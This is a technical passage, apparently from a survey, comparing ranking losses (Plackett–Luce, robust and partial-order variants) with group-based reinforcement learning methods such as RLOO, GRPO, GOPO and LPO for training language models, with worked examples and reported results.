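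Nobody observes φ directly, so Tang and Feng estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the responses and divided by its largest possible value. They weight each prompt by minus the logarithm of this ratio, in place of −log φ. A ratio of 5% gives a weight of 3.0 and a ratio of 20% gives 1.6, so prompts on which the model is more certain count for more. But the model's uncertainty about wording is only a rough guide to disagreement between judges, who might agree about responses to a prompt that allows many phrasings.

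### Guarding against wrong rankings

Wu and colleagues keep the Plackett–Luce loss but assume that some rankings may be wrong. For each list, they consider every probability distribution over the K! possible orders that gives the observed order a probability of at least 1 − ρ, which is the same as being within a total-variation distance ρ of the observed ranking. They train the model to minimize the expected loss under whichever of these distributions makes it largest.

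The worst distribution puts all of the remaining probability ρ on the order with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

L_robust = (1 − ρ) L_PL(observed order) + ρ L_PL(worst order).

Sorting the responses by the policy's current scores, from lowest to highest, gives the worst order. The Plackett–Luce loss is minus the sum of the scores plus the sum of the logarithms of the denominators. The sum of the scores is the same for every order, and the denominators are largest when the low-scoring responses come first, because the high-scoring ones then stay in more of them. Sorting takes on the order of K log K steps, while an exhaustive search would have to check K! orders.

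In the example, the observed order A, B, C, D has a loss of 2.36, and the worst order, D, C, A, B, has a loss of 4.64. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 2.59. The correction reduces the downward push on D from 0.65 to 0.50 and increases the push on B, which has the highest score, from 0.01 to 0.16.

The worst order depends only on the policy's scores, not on the judge's ranking, so the correction penalizes spreading the scores apart. For a single pair, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, while the robust loss is lowest at a gap of log[(1 − ρ)/ρ], about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05.

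Wu and colleagues prove two guarantees, both for log-linear policies. When the lists are fixed in advance, the robust loss is convex, and training gets within ε of its minimum using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². When the current policy generates the lists, the loss is no longer convex, and training approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters give no first-order improvement. The bound on the number of steps then grows roughly as K⁶. Neither guarantee means that the policy recovers the true ranking.

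To test the method, Wu and colleagues corrupted UltraFeedback rankings of four responses by either swapping the two adjacent responses with the closest ratings or moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores then matched uncorrupted rankings of unseen lists, measured by Kendall's tau.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
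|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapping near-ties did little damage, even when it affected every ranking. Putting the wrong response on top did far more damage, partly because it reverses up to three pairs instead of one. The robust loss with ρ = 0.05 helped most in this extreme case, but its other gains were below 0.01. The main results have no error bars. With ρ = 0.10, the robust loss did worse than plain Plackett–Luce in every row.

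In online training, a reward model ranked the policy's own responses. GPT-4 then compared the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Without the correction, the model won 25.0% of comparisons after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on lists of four. With the correction (ρ = 0.05), it won 27.7% and 28.9%. Lists of four did better than pairs only when the correction was used, and the correction made more difference than list length.

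### Summing over the rankings that fit

If the judge gives only a partial order, one can add up the probabilities of all the full rankings consistent with it. Yamashita and colleagues do this in Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which they designed for tasks with several automatic checks. One response ranks above another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more.

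Suppose program A passes the first two of three tests, B passes only the third, and C passes only the first. A beats C, but neither can be compared with B. Three of the six possible rankings put A above C. With exp s equal to 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, their Plackett–Luce probabilities are

- **A, B, C:** 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4
- **A, C, B:** 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12
- **B, A, C:** 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3

The total is 2/3, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats C. The loss is therefore the DPO loss on A and C, and it does not push B in either direction. Ranking the programs by number of tests passed would have put A above B, even though B passes a test that A fails.

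The loss takes other forms when more comparisons are available. Here a, b and c are the exponentials of the three scores, and T = a + b + c.

| What the judge reports | Rankings that fit | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All six | 1 |
| A above C | 3 | a/(a + c) |
| A above B and C | 2 | a/T |
| A and B above C | 2 | (a/T) · b/(b + c) + (b/T) · a/(a + c) |
| A above B above C | 1 | (a/T) · b/(b + c) |

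The row with A above both others gives the single-best loss, and the last row gives the full Plackett–Luce loss. A best–worst judgment of four responses can be handled the same way, by summing over the two rankings consistent with it. *Estimation of Stated Preferences from Incomplete Rankings* develops a likelihood of this kind for surveys that record only some of the best and worst places.

Yamashita and colleagues compute the sum without listing the rankings. For each subset of responses, they calculate the total probability that these responses fill the top places in a permitted order. They then extend the subset with any response for which all the responses known to be better are already included. Eight responses have only 256 subsets, compared with 40,320 possible orders. In their coding experiments, this calculation added less than 0.1% to the training time compared with GRPO.

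POLPO did better than separate DPO losses trained on the same comparisons on a set of short Python problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter model passed every test on 44.7% of the problems with POLPO and 39.7% with DPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.9% and 66.3%. On IFM5, a test of following several instructions at once, the two methods were almost equal, at 61.3% and 61.0%. The comparisons all came from automatic checks, so the results don't show how well POLPO would handle human rankings with gaps. POLPO learns nothing from a group in which no response beats another.

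### Ties

The same summation is a common way to handle ties. *Models for rank-ordered alternatives* documents it for a probit model in the statistics program Stata, which evaluates every possible way of breaking a tie. A four-way tie requires 24 likelihoods, and in one example, keeping the ties made the calculation about seven times slower. *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings* (Albagli, 2026) shows that an older model for coarse rankings, in which people only sort options into ordered groups, is equivalent to a rank-ordered logit with ties.

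Summing over the ways to break a tie assumes that the judge has a strict order in mind but hasn't reported it. If A and B tie and there are no other responses, the probabilities of A above B and B above A add up to 1, so the loss is zero whatever their scores. If the judge means that A and B are equally good, this loss ignores that information. Counting the tie as half a win for each response would use it, because the average of the two DPO losses is lowest when the scores are equal.

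Which treatment is better depends on why judges report ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons, and those who reported more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Some ties therefore seem to reflect the annotator's reluctance to choose, and pulling the scores together would be a mistake in those cases.

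### Cycles

Suppose a third of judges rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. Fitting Plackett–Luce to these rankings gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. The DPO loss over all pairs gives the same result.

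None of the three remedies solves this problem. Mallows-RMJ assumes a single central ranking, which must contradict at least one of the majorities. The robust loss still gives each response one score. A partial-order likelihood cannot use the three majority preferences together, because no ranking satisfies all three and so their total probability is zero.

The way judgments are collected can also hide cycles. A judge who has to give a ranking must break any cycle in their preferences, and a sorting algorithm skips the comparisons that would reveal one. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot produce a cycle.

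To represent cycles, one can replace the scores with a model that takes two responses and predicts which one wins. Training then aims for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy, called a Nash equilibrium. In the example, that policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each.

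## Group baselines and the variance of the gradient

The losses in the earlier sections turn a judged group of responses into comparisons. Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO also sample a group of responses to each prompt, but they use the group mainly to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the policy's average reward is the sum of π_θ(y|x) r(x,y) over all possible responses. Its gradient is Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π_θ(y|x), which has far too many terms to compute. But ∇π_θ equals π_θ ∇log π_θ, so the sum is an average over the policy's own responses:

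∇E[r(x,y)] = E[r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)].

This is the policy gradient. To estimate it, one samples some responses, multiplies each response's ∇log π_θ by its reward, and averages the results. The method never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a person, a model or a rule.

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 10 and B with reward 9, and the policy has one parameter θ, with π_θ(A) = σ(θ). When both responses are equally likely, ∇log π_θ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Sampling A gives an estimate of 5, and sampling B gives −4.5. The average equals the true gradient, 0.25, but the standard deviation is 4.75. Reducing the standard deviation to the size of the gradient would require averaging 361 samples.

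The cause is that both rewards are large and positive, so every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, whether it is the better one or not. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This does not change the average, because

E[b ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = b ∇(Σ_y π_θ(y|x)) = b ∇1 = 0.

The first step takes b outside the sum, which is allowed only if b does not depend on the response. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With b = 9.5 in the example, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 from A and (−0.5) × (−0.5) from B. Both equal 0.25, so the estimate no longer varies with which response is sampled.

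The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The usual baseline is the average reward, though it is not always the best one. The variance is lowest when the baseline b is an average of the rewards weighted by the squared length of ∇log π_θ. If A has a probability of 90%, the standard deviation is 2.73 with no baseline, 0.24 with the average reward of 9.9, and 0 with the optimal baseline of 9.1, so a roughly right baseline gives most of the benefit.

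The average reward is also no longer the optimal baseline when the gradient reweights responses by the ratio of their probabilities under two policies. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive a correction that adds twice the covariance between the reward and log[π_θ/π_ref] to the baseline. In two models, this covariance grew throughout training as the policy became more confident in its correct answers. They report that the correction cut the variance of the gradient by 25% to 35%.

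PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward. The critic takes up memory and its predictions can be wrong. The baseline can instead be computed from the rewards of several responses sampled for the same prompt.

### Leave-one-out and GRPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought a method called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to language models, crediting the estimator to Kool and colleagues (2019). The baseline for each of K responses is the average reward of the other K − 1:

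A_i = r_i − (1/(K−1)) Σ r_j, summed over j ≠ i.

With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the best response has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of 2. The estimated gradient is the mean of A_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) over the group. RLOO treats a whole response as a single action, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains, so it needs no estimate of the value of a half-finished answer. Lambert points out that the method leaves out a response's own reward so that the baseline is independent of that response, as the proof above requires, and the estimate stays unbiased.

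GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives the formula as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_K)) / std(r₁, …, r_K).

Positive advantages push a response's probability up and negative ones push it down.

| Advantage | Reward 4 | Reward 3 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
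| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| Reward minus group mean | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The group mean includes the response's own reward, although a baseline should not depend on the response it is applied to. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this only multiplies every RLOO advantage by (K−1)/K, which is 3/4 here, and a higher learning rate makes up for that.

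Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. Rewards of 4.03, 4.02, 4.01 and 4.00 give the same GRPO advantages as rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, whereas RLOO's advantages would be 100 times smaller for the first set than for the second. GRPO therefore gives four responses with nearly equal rewards as much weight in the gradient as four with very different rewards.

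GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token in it. To allow several updates on the same responses, it multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. It clips this ratio so that moving it beyond a set limit doesn't improve the objective further. On the first update the ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. GRPO also adds a KL penalty to the loss, although many developers now leave it out.

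A larger group gives a less noisy baseline. The average of K − 1 rewards has a variance of Var(r)/(K−1), so the variance of an RLOO advantage is K/(K−1) times what it would be if the average reward were known exactly. It is twice as large with two responses, 14% larger with eight, and 7% larger with 16, so improving the baseline by adding responses beyond eight reduces the advantage's variance only slightly.

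RLOO can also be written without any baseline. With g_i short for ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), a little algebra turns its estimate into

the average over all pairs of ½ (r_i − r_j)(g_i − g_j).

Each term is the gradient estimate RLOO would compute from that pair alone, so RLOO on a group is a pairwise method averaged over every pair. Each pair shifts probability from the worse response to the better one in proportion to the gap in reward.

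### Why a ranking loss has no baseline

The derivatives of DPO and Plackett–Luce losses also sum to zero within a group, as in a policy gradient with a baseline, but these losses don't need a baseline because they never multiply a gradient by a raw reward. Adding 100 to every reward would make a policy gradient without a baseline far noisier, but it would not change a ranking loss, because the order of the responses would stay the same.

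Offline training is also noisy, because judges make mistakes and each batch contains only some of the prompts. Subtracting an average reward reduces neither source of noise.

Group size also has a different effect in the two settings. Under RLOO, the expected gradient is the same for two responses as for 16, and a larger group only makes the estimate more precise. With a ranking loss, going from two responses to four changes the loss itself, and the benefit is the statistical efficiency discussed earlier, since each prompt supplies more comparisons. Evidence that large groups stabilize reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that long rankings improve DPO, or vice versa.

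### Correct answers against wrong ones

The two kinds of method come closest when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a group of K has m correct answers and n wrong ones, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). With two correct answers out of eight, these are 1.73 and −0.58. Bay and Yearick show that the update for the prompt, before any clipping, is then exactly

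sd × (mean of g over the correct answers − mean of g over the wrong answers), where sd = √(mn)/K

is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the standard deviation as a multiplier because, without the division, the multiplier would be its square.

The difference between the two means equals the average difference over all mn pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, as *When Right Meets Wrong* also notes. GRPO therefore contrasts every correct answer with every wrong one. Its update has the same direction as the margin loss's update and, at the start of training, the all-pairs DPO loss's update.

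*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, without clipping, GRPO and DPO both sum terms of the form g(correct) − g(wrong) and differ only in the positive weights on those terms. DPO's weights vary from pair to pair, and each shrinks once the policy has separated its pair. GRPO gives all pairs in a group the same weight, which depends only on how many answers were correct. It stops updating the policy when new groups are all correct or all wrong.

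The multiplier also determines how much each problem counts. The table gives the multiplier for groups of eight, with the division and without it, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Correct answers out of 8 | 0 or 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the largest multiplier to problems where half the sampled answers are correct. A problem with one correct answer out of eight gets 66% of that maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems. In the limit of large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which is steeper near 0 and 1.

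Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of GRPO's total multiplier and 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. They also ran a simulation with groups of eight, in which each of 6,000 problems had its own one-parameter policy. There the gap was much smaller, at 17.0% against 14.3%. After 150 steps, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. In a language model, progress on one problem affects others, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict results.

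### Two responses instead of sixteen

When a group has two responses with unequal rewards, the mean reward is halfway between the two rewards, and GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, however large the gap. The update is ½(g_w − g_l), which has the same direction as DPO's update for that pair. If the rewards are equal, there is no update.

For this reason, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried GRPO with groups of two in *It Takes Two*, although two rewards are far too few to estimate a mean and a standard deviation well. They argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good and bad responses, and that an accurate baseline matters little.

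They argue in part that subtracting the wrong answer's gradient from the correct one's cancels shared noise. If the two gradients have correlation ρ, subtracting the best multiple of one from the other multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so the variance falls only if they are correlated. This condition is hard to meet because GRPO samples the responses to a prompt independently. For any given prompt, the two gradients are therefore uncorrelated, and subtracting one from the other adds their variances. Any correlation must come from differences between prompts.

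A simpler argument in the same paper is more convincing. The noise that matters for an update is that of the whole batch. A batch of 512 responses can hold 32 prompts with 16 responses each or 256 prompts with two each. The smaller groups have noisier baselines, but the batch averages over eight times as many prompts.

Wu, Ma and colleagues compared these two batches. They trained three models for ten passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, from either MATH or a sample of the DAPO-Math dataset. The table shows each model's average accuracy on five other sets of problems.

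| Model and training data | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
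| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

According to the paper's summary, groups of two kept 98.1% of the larger groups' performance with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. That percentage includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy, which is still a good result for an eighth of the responses. The two settings were almost equal overall in how often at least one of 32 attempts solved a problem.

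The experiment does not isolate group size. In the runs with groups of two, each update covered eight times as many prompts, so there were an eighth as many updates, and the learning rate was eight times as high to compensate. The results have no error bars. In a further test without the division by the standard deviation, groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 followed similar curves, but training reward rose with the total number of responses.

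The main worry with small groups is that the policy may never produce a correct answer to a hard problem. *It Takes Two* proves that visiting a problem eight times with two responses per visit is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as visiting it once with 16, provided the policy does not get worse between visits. But the proof assumes the same total number of responses, and in the main experiment each problem received 20 over the whole run with groups of two and 160 with groups of 16. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and does not improve, its chance of producing a correct answer during the run is 18% with groups of two and 80% with groups of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two for problems with success rates between 30% and 70%, and larger groups for hard ones.

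Under RLOO, group size affects only the noise in the update, but under GRPO it also changes what the policy learns to maximise. With groups of two, GRPO's expected update for a single problem is exactly the gradient of the success rate p. Large groups put extra weight on problems where p is close to 0 or 1.

### Groups that teach nothing

When all the answers in a group are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability

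p^K + (1 − p)^K.

| Success rate | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 82% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 91% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight responses and 17% of groups of 64 would provide no training signal. Drawing groups of eight from Llama's recorded answers gave almost the same figure, 43%. No group size would help with 11% of the problems, because the model's 64 attempts at each were either all right or all wrong.

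These empty groups do not bias RLOO, whose average over all groups is still the correct gradient, but they waste computation. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it learned fastest per update but needed 3.5 times as many responses. *It Takes Two* reports that in a longer run on MATH, groups of two with resampling overtook ordinary groups of 16 in less time. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a way to forecast how often a prompt's groups will be unanimous, so that a developer can avoid using computation on prompts where this is common.

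Avoiding unanimous groups is not enough to make small groups behave like large ones under GRPO. For a problem with a 5% success rate, the expected multiplier at K = 8 is only 54% of its large-group limit. Reaching 95% of the limit takes 69 responses, compared with 11 for a problem with a 50% success rate. A fixed group size therefore gives hard problems less weight than they have in the large-group formula.

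### Ranks in place of rewards

Responses that can be marked right or wrong don't need to be ranked, but most writing tasks have no checkable answer, so their reward comes from a reward model. That model is trained on comparisons, so its ordering of responses may be more reliable than the size of the gaps between its scores. For this reason, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026, *GOPO*) changed one step of GRPO to create Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO). They rank the group by reward, give the best response an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly in between.

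For rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the GOPO advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, the same as RLOO's and 1.49 times GRPO's. The methods differ when the rewards are unevenly spaced. If the best response scores 10 instead of 4, the mean rises to 4, above the second-best response's score of 3, and only GOPO still gives that response a positive advantage.

| Advantage | Reward 10 | Reward 3 | Reward 2 | Reward 1 |
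|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | 8.00 | −1.33 | −2.67 | −4.00 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | −0.28 | −0.57 | −0.85 |
| GOPO | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |

Choi and colleagues used GOPO and GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 then compared the two methods' outputs after equal numbers of training steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts and 46% to 59% on chat. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. At that point, it won 50% to 53% of comparisons against the final GRPO model.

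Some of this speed may have nothing to do with ranks. Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, GOPO increases the variance of the gradient by a factor of 4(K+1)/(3(K−1)), which is 1.7 for groups of eight. This is because GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, by about 31% on average for eight responses. Choi and colleagues connect the larger gradients with faster movement away from the reference policy. A fairer test of what the ranks contribute would compare GOPO with GRPO after scaling up GRPO's advantages by the same amount.

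### Adding a DPO loss to GRPO

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) keeps GRPO's advantages and adds a DPO loss on pairs of responses from the same group. Any two responses whose rewards differ by more than a set margin form a pair, and the one with the higher reward is preferred. The method adjusts the weight of the DPO loss during training to keep that loss a steady share of the total.

The motivation for applying a DPO loss within groups is that GRPO reduces all the comparisons in a group to one advantage per response. The pairwise form of RLOO shows that this reduction loses little information, since the advantages already contrast every pair. The DPO loss adds extra weight on misranked pairs.

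Yari and Koto trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using groups of eight responses. The reward combined correctness, formatting and how well the model judged its own confidence, so two correct answers could differ in reward and form a pair. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, with GRPO first and AMIR-GRPO second.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
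|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.4 → 27.0 | 36.2 → 36.4 | 22.2 → 22.7 |
| Minerva | 25.2 → 26.3 | 35.2 → 35.9 | 20.9 → 21.9 |
| AQUA-RAT | 52.6 → 54.0 | 59.0 → 60.0 | 50.8 → 51.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 45.0 → 47.8 | 29.4 → 35.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 19.0 → 23.1 | 27.4 → 30.2 | 13.9 → 15.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |

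Scores on GSM8K itself barely changed, but all 18 results on the other tests improved. This consistency is more persuasive than any single gain. On AIME 2025, for example, each model attempted 30 problems eight times, so the rise from 0.8% to 2.1% means five correct answers out of 240 instead of two. The results have no error bars, and the gains varied with β, whose best value differed between models and tests.

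### Fitting a target distribution

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, bring group sampling closer still to a listwise loss. Their method, LPO, compares two distributions over the K sampled responses:

- **The policy's distribution** is a softmax over log[π_θ(y|x)/π_b(y|x)], where π_b is the policy that generated the responses. At the first update it gives every response a share of 1/K.
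- **The target** is, at that point, a softmax over the rewards divided by a temperature τ, so better responses have larger shares.

Training moves the policy's distribution towards the target. Qu and colleagues show that ordinary group methods implicitly do the same. On the first update after sampling, their policy gradient is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL divergence, KL(policy ‖ target). RLOO corresponds to a temperature τ of 1, and GRPO to τ equal to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of eight is correct, its share of the target is 28% at RLOO's temperature and 75% at GRPO's.

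GRPO and LPO differ when the policy trains on the same responses several times. GRPO's advantages stay fixed, so its updates keep pushing the policy in the same direction until clipping stops them. LPO recalculates its coefficients at every update, and they shrink to zero as the policy approaches the target.

LPO can also use the forward direction, KL(target ‖ policy), which gives different coefficients from the beginning. Each coefficient is then a response's current share minus its target share, as in InfoNCA, but computed on new samples instead of a fixed dataset. For rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and GRPO's temperature, the coefficients are −0.36, 0.00, +0.15 and +0.21. GRPO raises the second-best response, while LPO leaves it nearly unchanged because its current share, a quarter, is already about equal to its target share.

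The forward coefficients never exceed 1 in magnitude and sum to zero, which Qu and colleagues describe as built-in variance reduction. They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, and report higher accuracy during training and more varied responses than policy gradients with the same targets. This comparison is cleaner than GOPO's because the targets match, so the methods differ mainly in how they approach the target.

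### Ranking without a group

All of these methods need several responses from the same starting point. This is easy to arrange for a mathematics problem but hard for an agent working on a live system, because its first attempt may change the system before the second. *Follow the Winners* removes this requirement. It stores recent attempts in a buffer, repeatedly draws a small random batch, and trains the policy to imitate the best few attempts in each batch.

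When each batch has four attempts and one winner, the best attempt in a large buffer gets four times the average weight, the median attempt gets half the average, and the worst gets almost none. The method uses no baseline and never directly lowers the probability of a bad attempt. Its comparisons can mix tasks, however, so a good attempt at a hard task may lose to an ordinary success at an easy one.

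Using ranks instead of rewards also changes what the policy learns when outcomes are partly random. Suppose one strategy always earns 5, and another earns 6 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.6. The second strategy wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a method that uses only ranks favours it, while subtracting the mean reward favours the first. *Follow the Winners* describes DPO and its own method as risk-seeking to a limited degree for this reason. GRPO in groups of two would also favour the second strategy, despite its lower average, because it ignores the size of the gap between the two rewards. Rare, enormous rewards cannot distort ranks, though. In small simulated decision problems with such rewards, GRPO failed to find the best option, while both rank-based methods remained stable.

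The method also worked on two tasks for language-model agents. On question answering with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 35.5% accuracy. An earlier paper reported 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO, so differences in set-up could explain the small lead. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, keeping the best one or two of five attempts did about as well as GRPO and PPO.

Keeping the best three of the five attempts in each batch failed, and the success rate peaked at around 40% before collapsing. Sokoban attempts either succeed or fail, so when 40% of the attempts in the buffer are successes, 68% of batches contain fewer than three. Failures fill the remaining places, and the policy then imitates them, which lowers the success rate further. If only the best attempt were kept, 8% of batches would have no success to imitate. REINFORCE++, which uses neither a critic nor repeated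 attempts at the same puzzle, learned more slowly on Sokoban and varied widely between runs.

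## KL regularisation to the reference policy

GRPO and DPO both use a reference policy to limit how far training moves the model. GRPO estimates a KL penalty on the responses it samples and subtracts it from the objective. DPO and its listwise extensions never compute a KL divergence, and the reference policy enters their losses only through the implicit reward, s(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where β sets how much probability has to change to produce a given change in score. If the scores of two responses differ by 0.5, their odds have changed from those under the reference policy by a factor of 2.7 when β = 0.5, and by a factor of 148 when β = 0.1.

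### GRPO's penalty

For each sampled response, GRPO subtracts β times

D = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1.

In practice, developers compute D for each token, using a formula known as the K3 estimator, which John Schulman described in a 2020 blog post. OpenAI used the more obvious estimator, K1, or log(π_θ/π_ref), for InstructGPT. Both average to KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) when the responses come from the current policy, but only K1 can be negative for a single token, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the current policy gives them 40% and 60%. K1 is then 0.69 for the first response and −0.29 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.05. Weighted by the current policy's probabilities, both estimators average 0.105.

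GRPO's estimator D has the right average but the wrong gradient, because GRPO differentiates it with the sampled responses held fixed. A change in the policy alters each response's log-ratio and also how often the policy produces that response, and GRPO's gradient omits the change in frequency. The resulting push on a response's log-probability is β(1 − π_ref/π_θ), which lowers responses that have become more probable than under the reference and raises those that have become less probable. The downward push never exceeds β, however far a response has risen, whereas with the correct gradient it would keep growing with the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref.

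Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the practical effect of this bias by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, using RLOO with five responses per problem. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and it produced better models than the biased versions on mathematics and college science questions. GRPO's arrangement, which puts K3 in the loss, also trained stably, but putting K3 in the reward made training collapse. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and training was unstable at several values of β.

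### The policy that GRPO's penalty leads to

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where GRPO's training comes to rest, leaving clipping aside. Let A(y) be the expected advantage of response y when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. At rest, the upward push A(y) must balance the downward push β(1 − π_ref/π) for every response that the policy still produces. Solving for π gives

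π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − A(y)/β).

The optimum behind DPO instead multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and normalises. GRPO's formula falls off far more slowly for bad responses. With β = 0.04, a response with an advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its reference probability. The reason is that GRPO's penalty has, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises abandoning responses that the reference policy produces. (Vojnovic and Yun call this direction the reverse KL. Most papers on language models use that name for KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).)

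The table shows the final probability of the better response under each formula, using the earlier example of a prompt with two possible responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 20%, and the other has a reward of 0.

| β | Optimum behind DPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.04 | over 99.9% | 97% | 99.9% |

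If the rewards were 0.1 and 0, the GRPO columns would stay the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The DPO column would fall to 22%, 27% and 75%, so the same β has different effects in the two methods.

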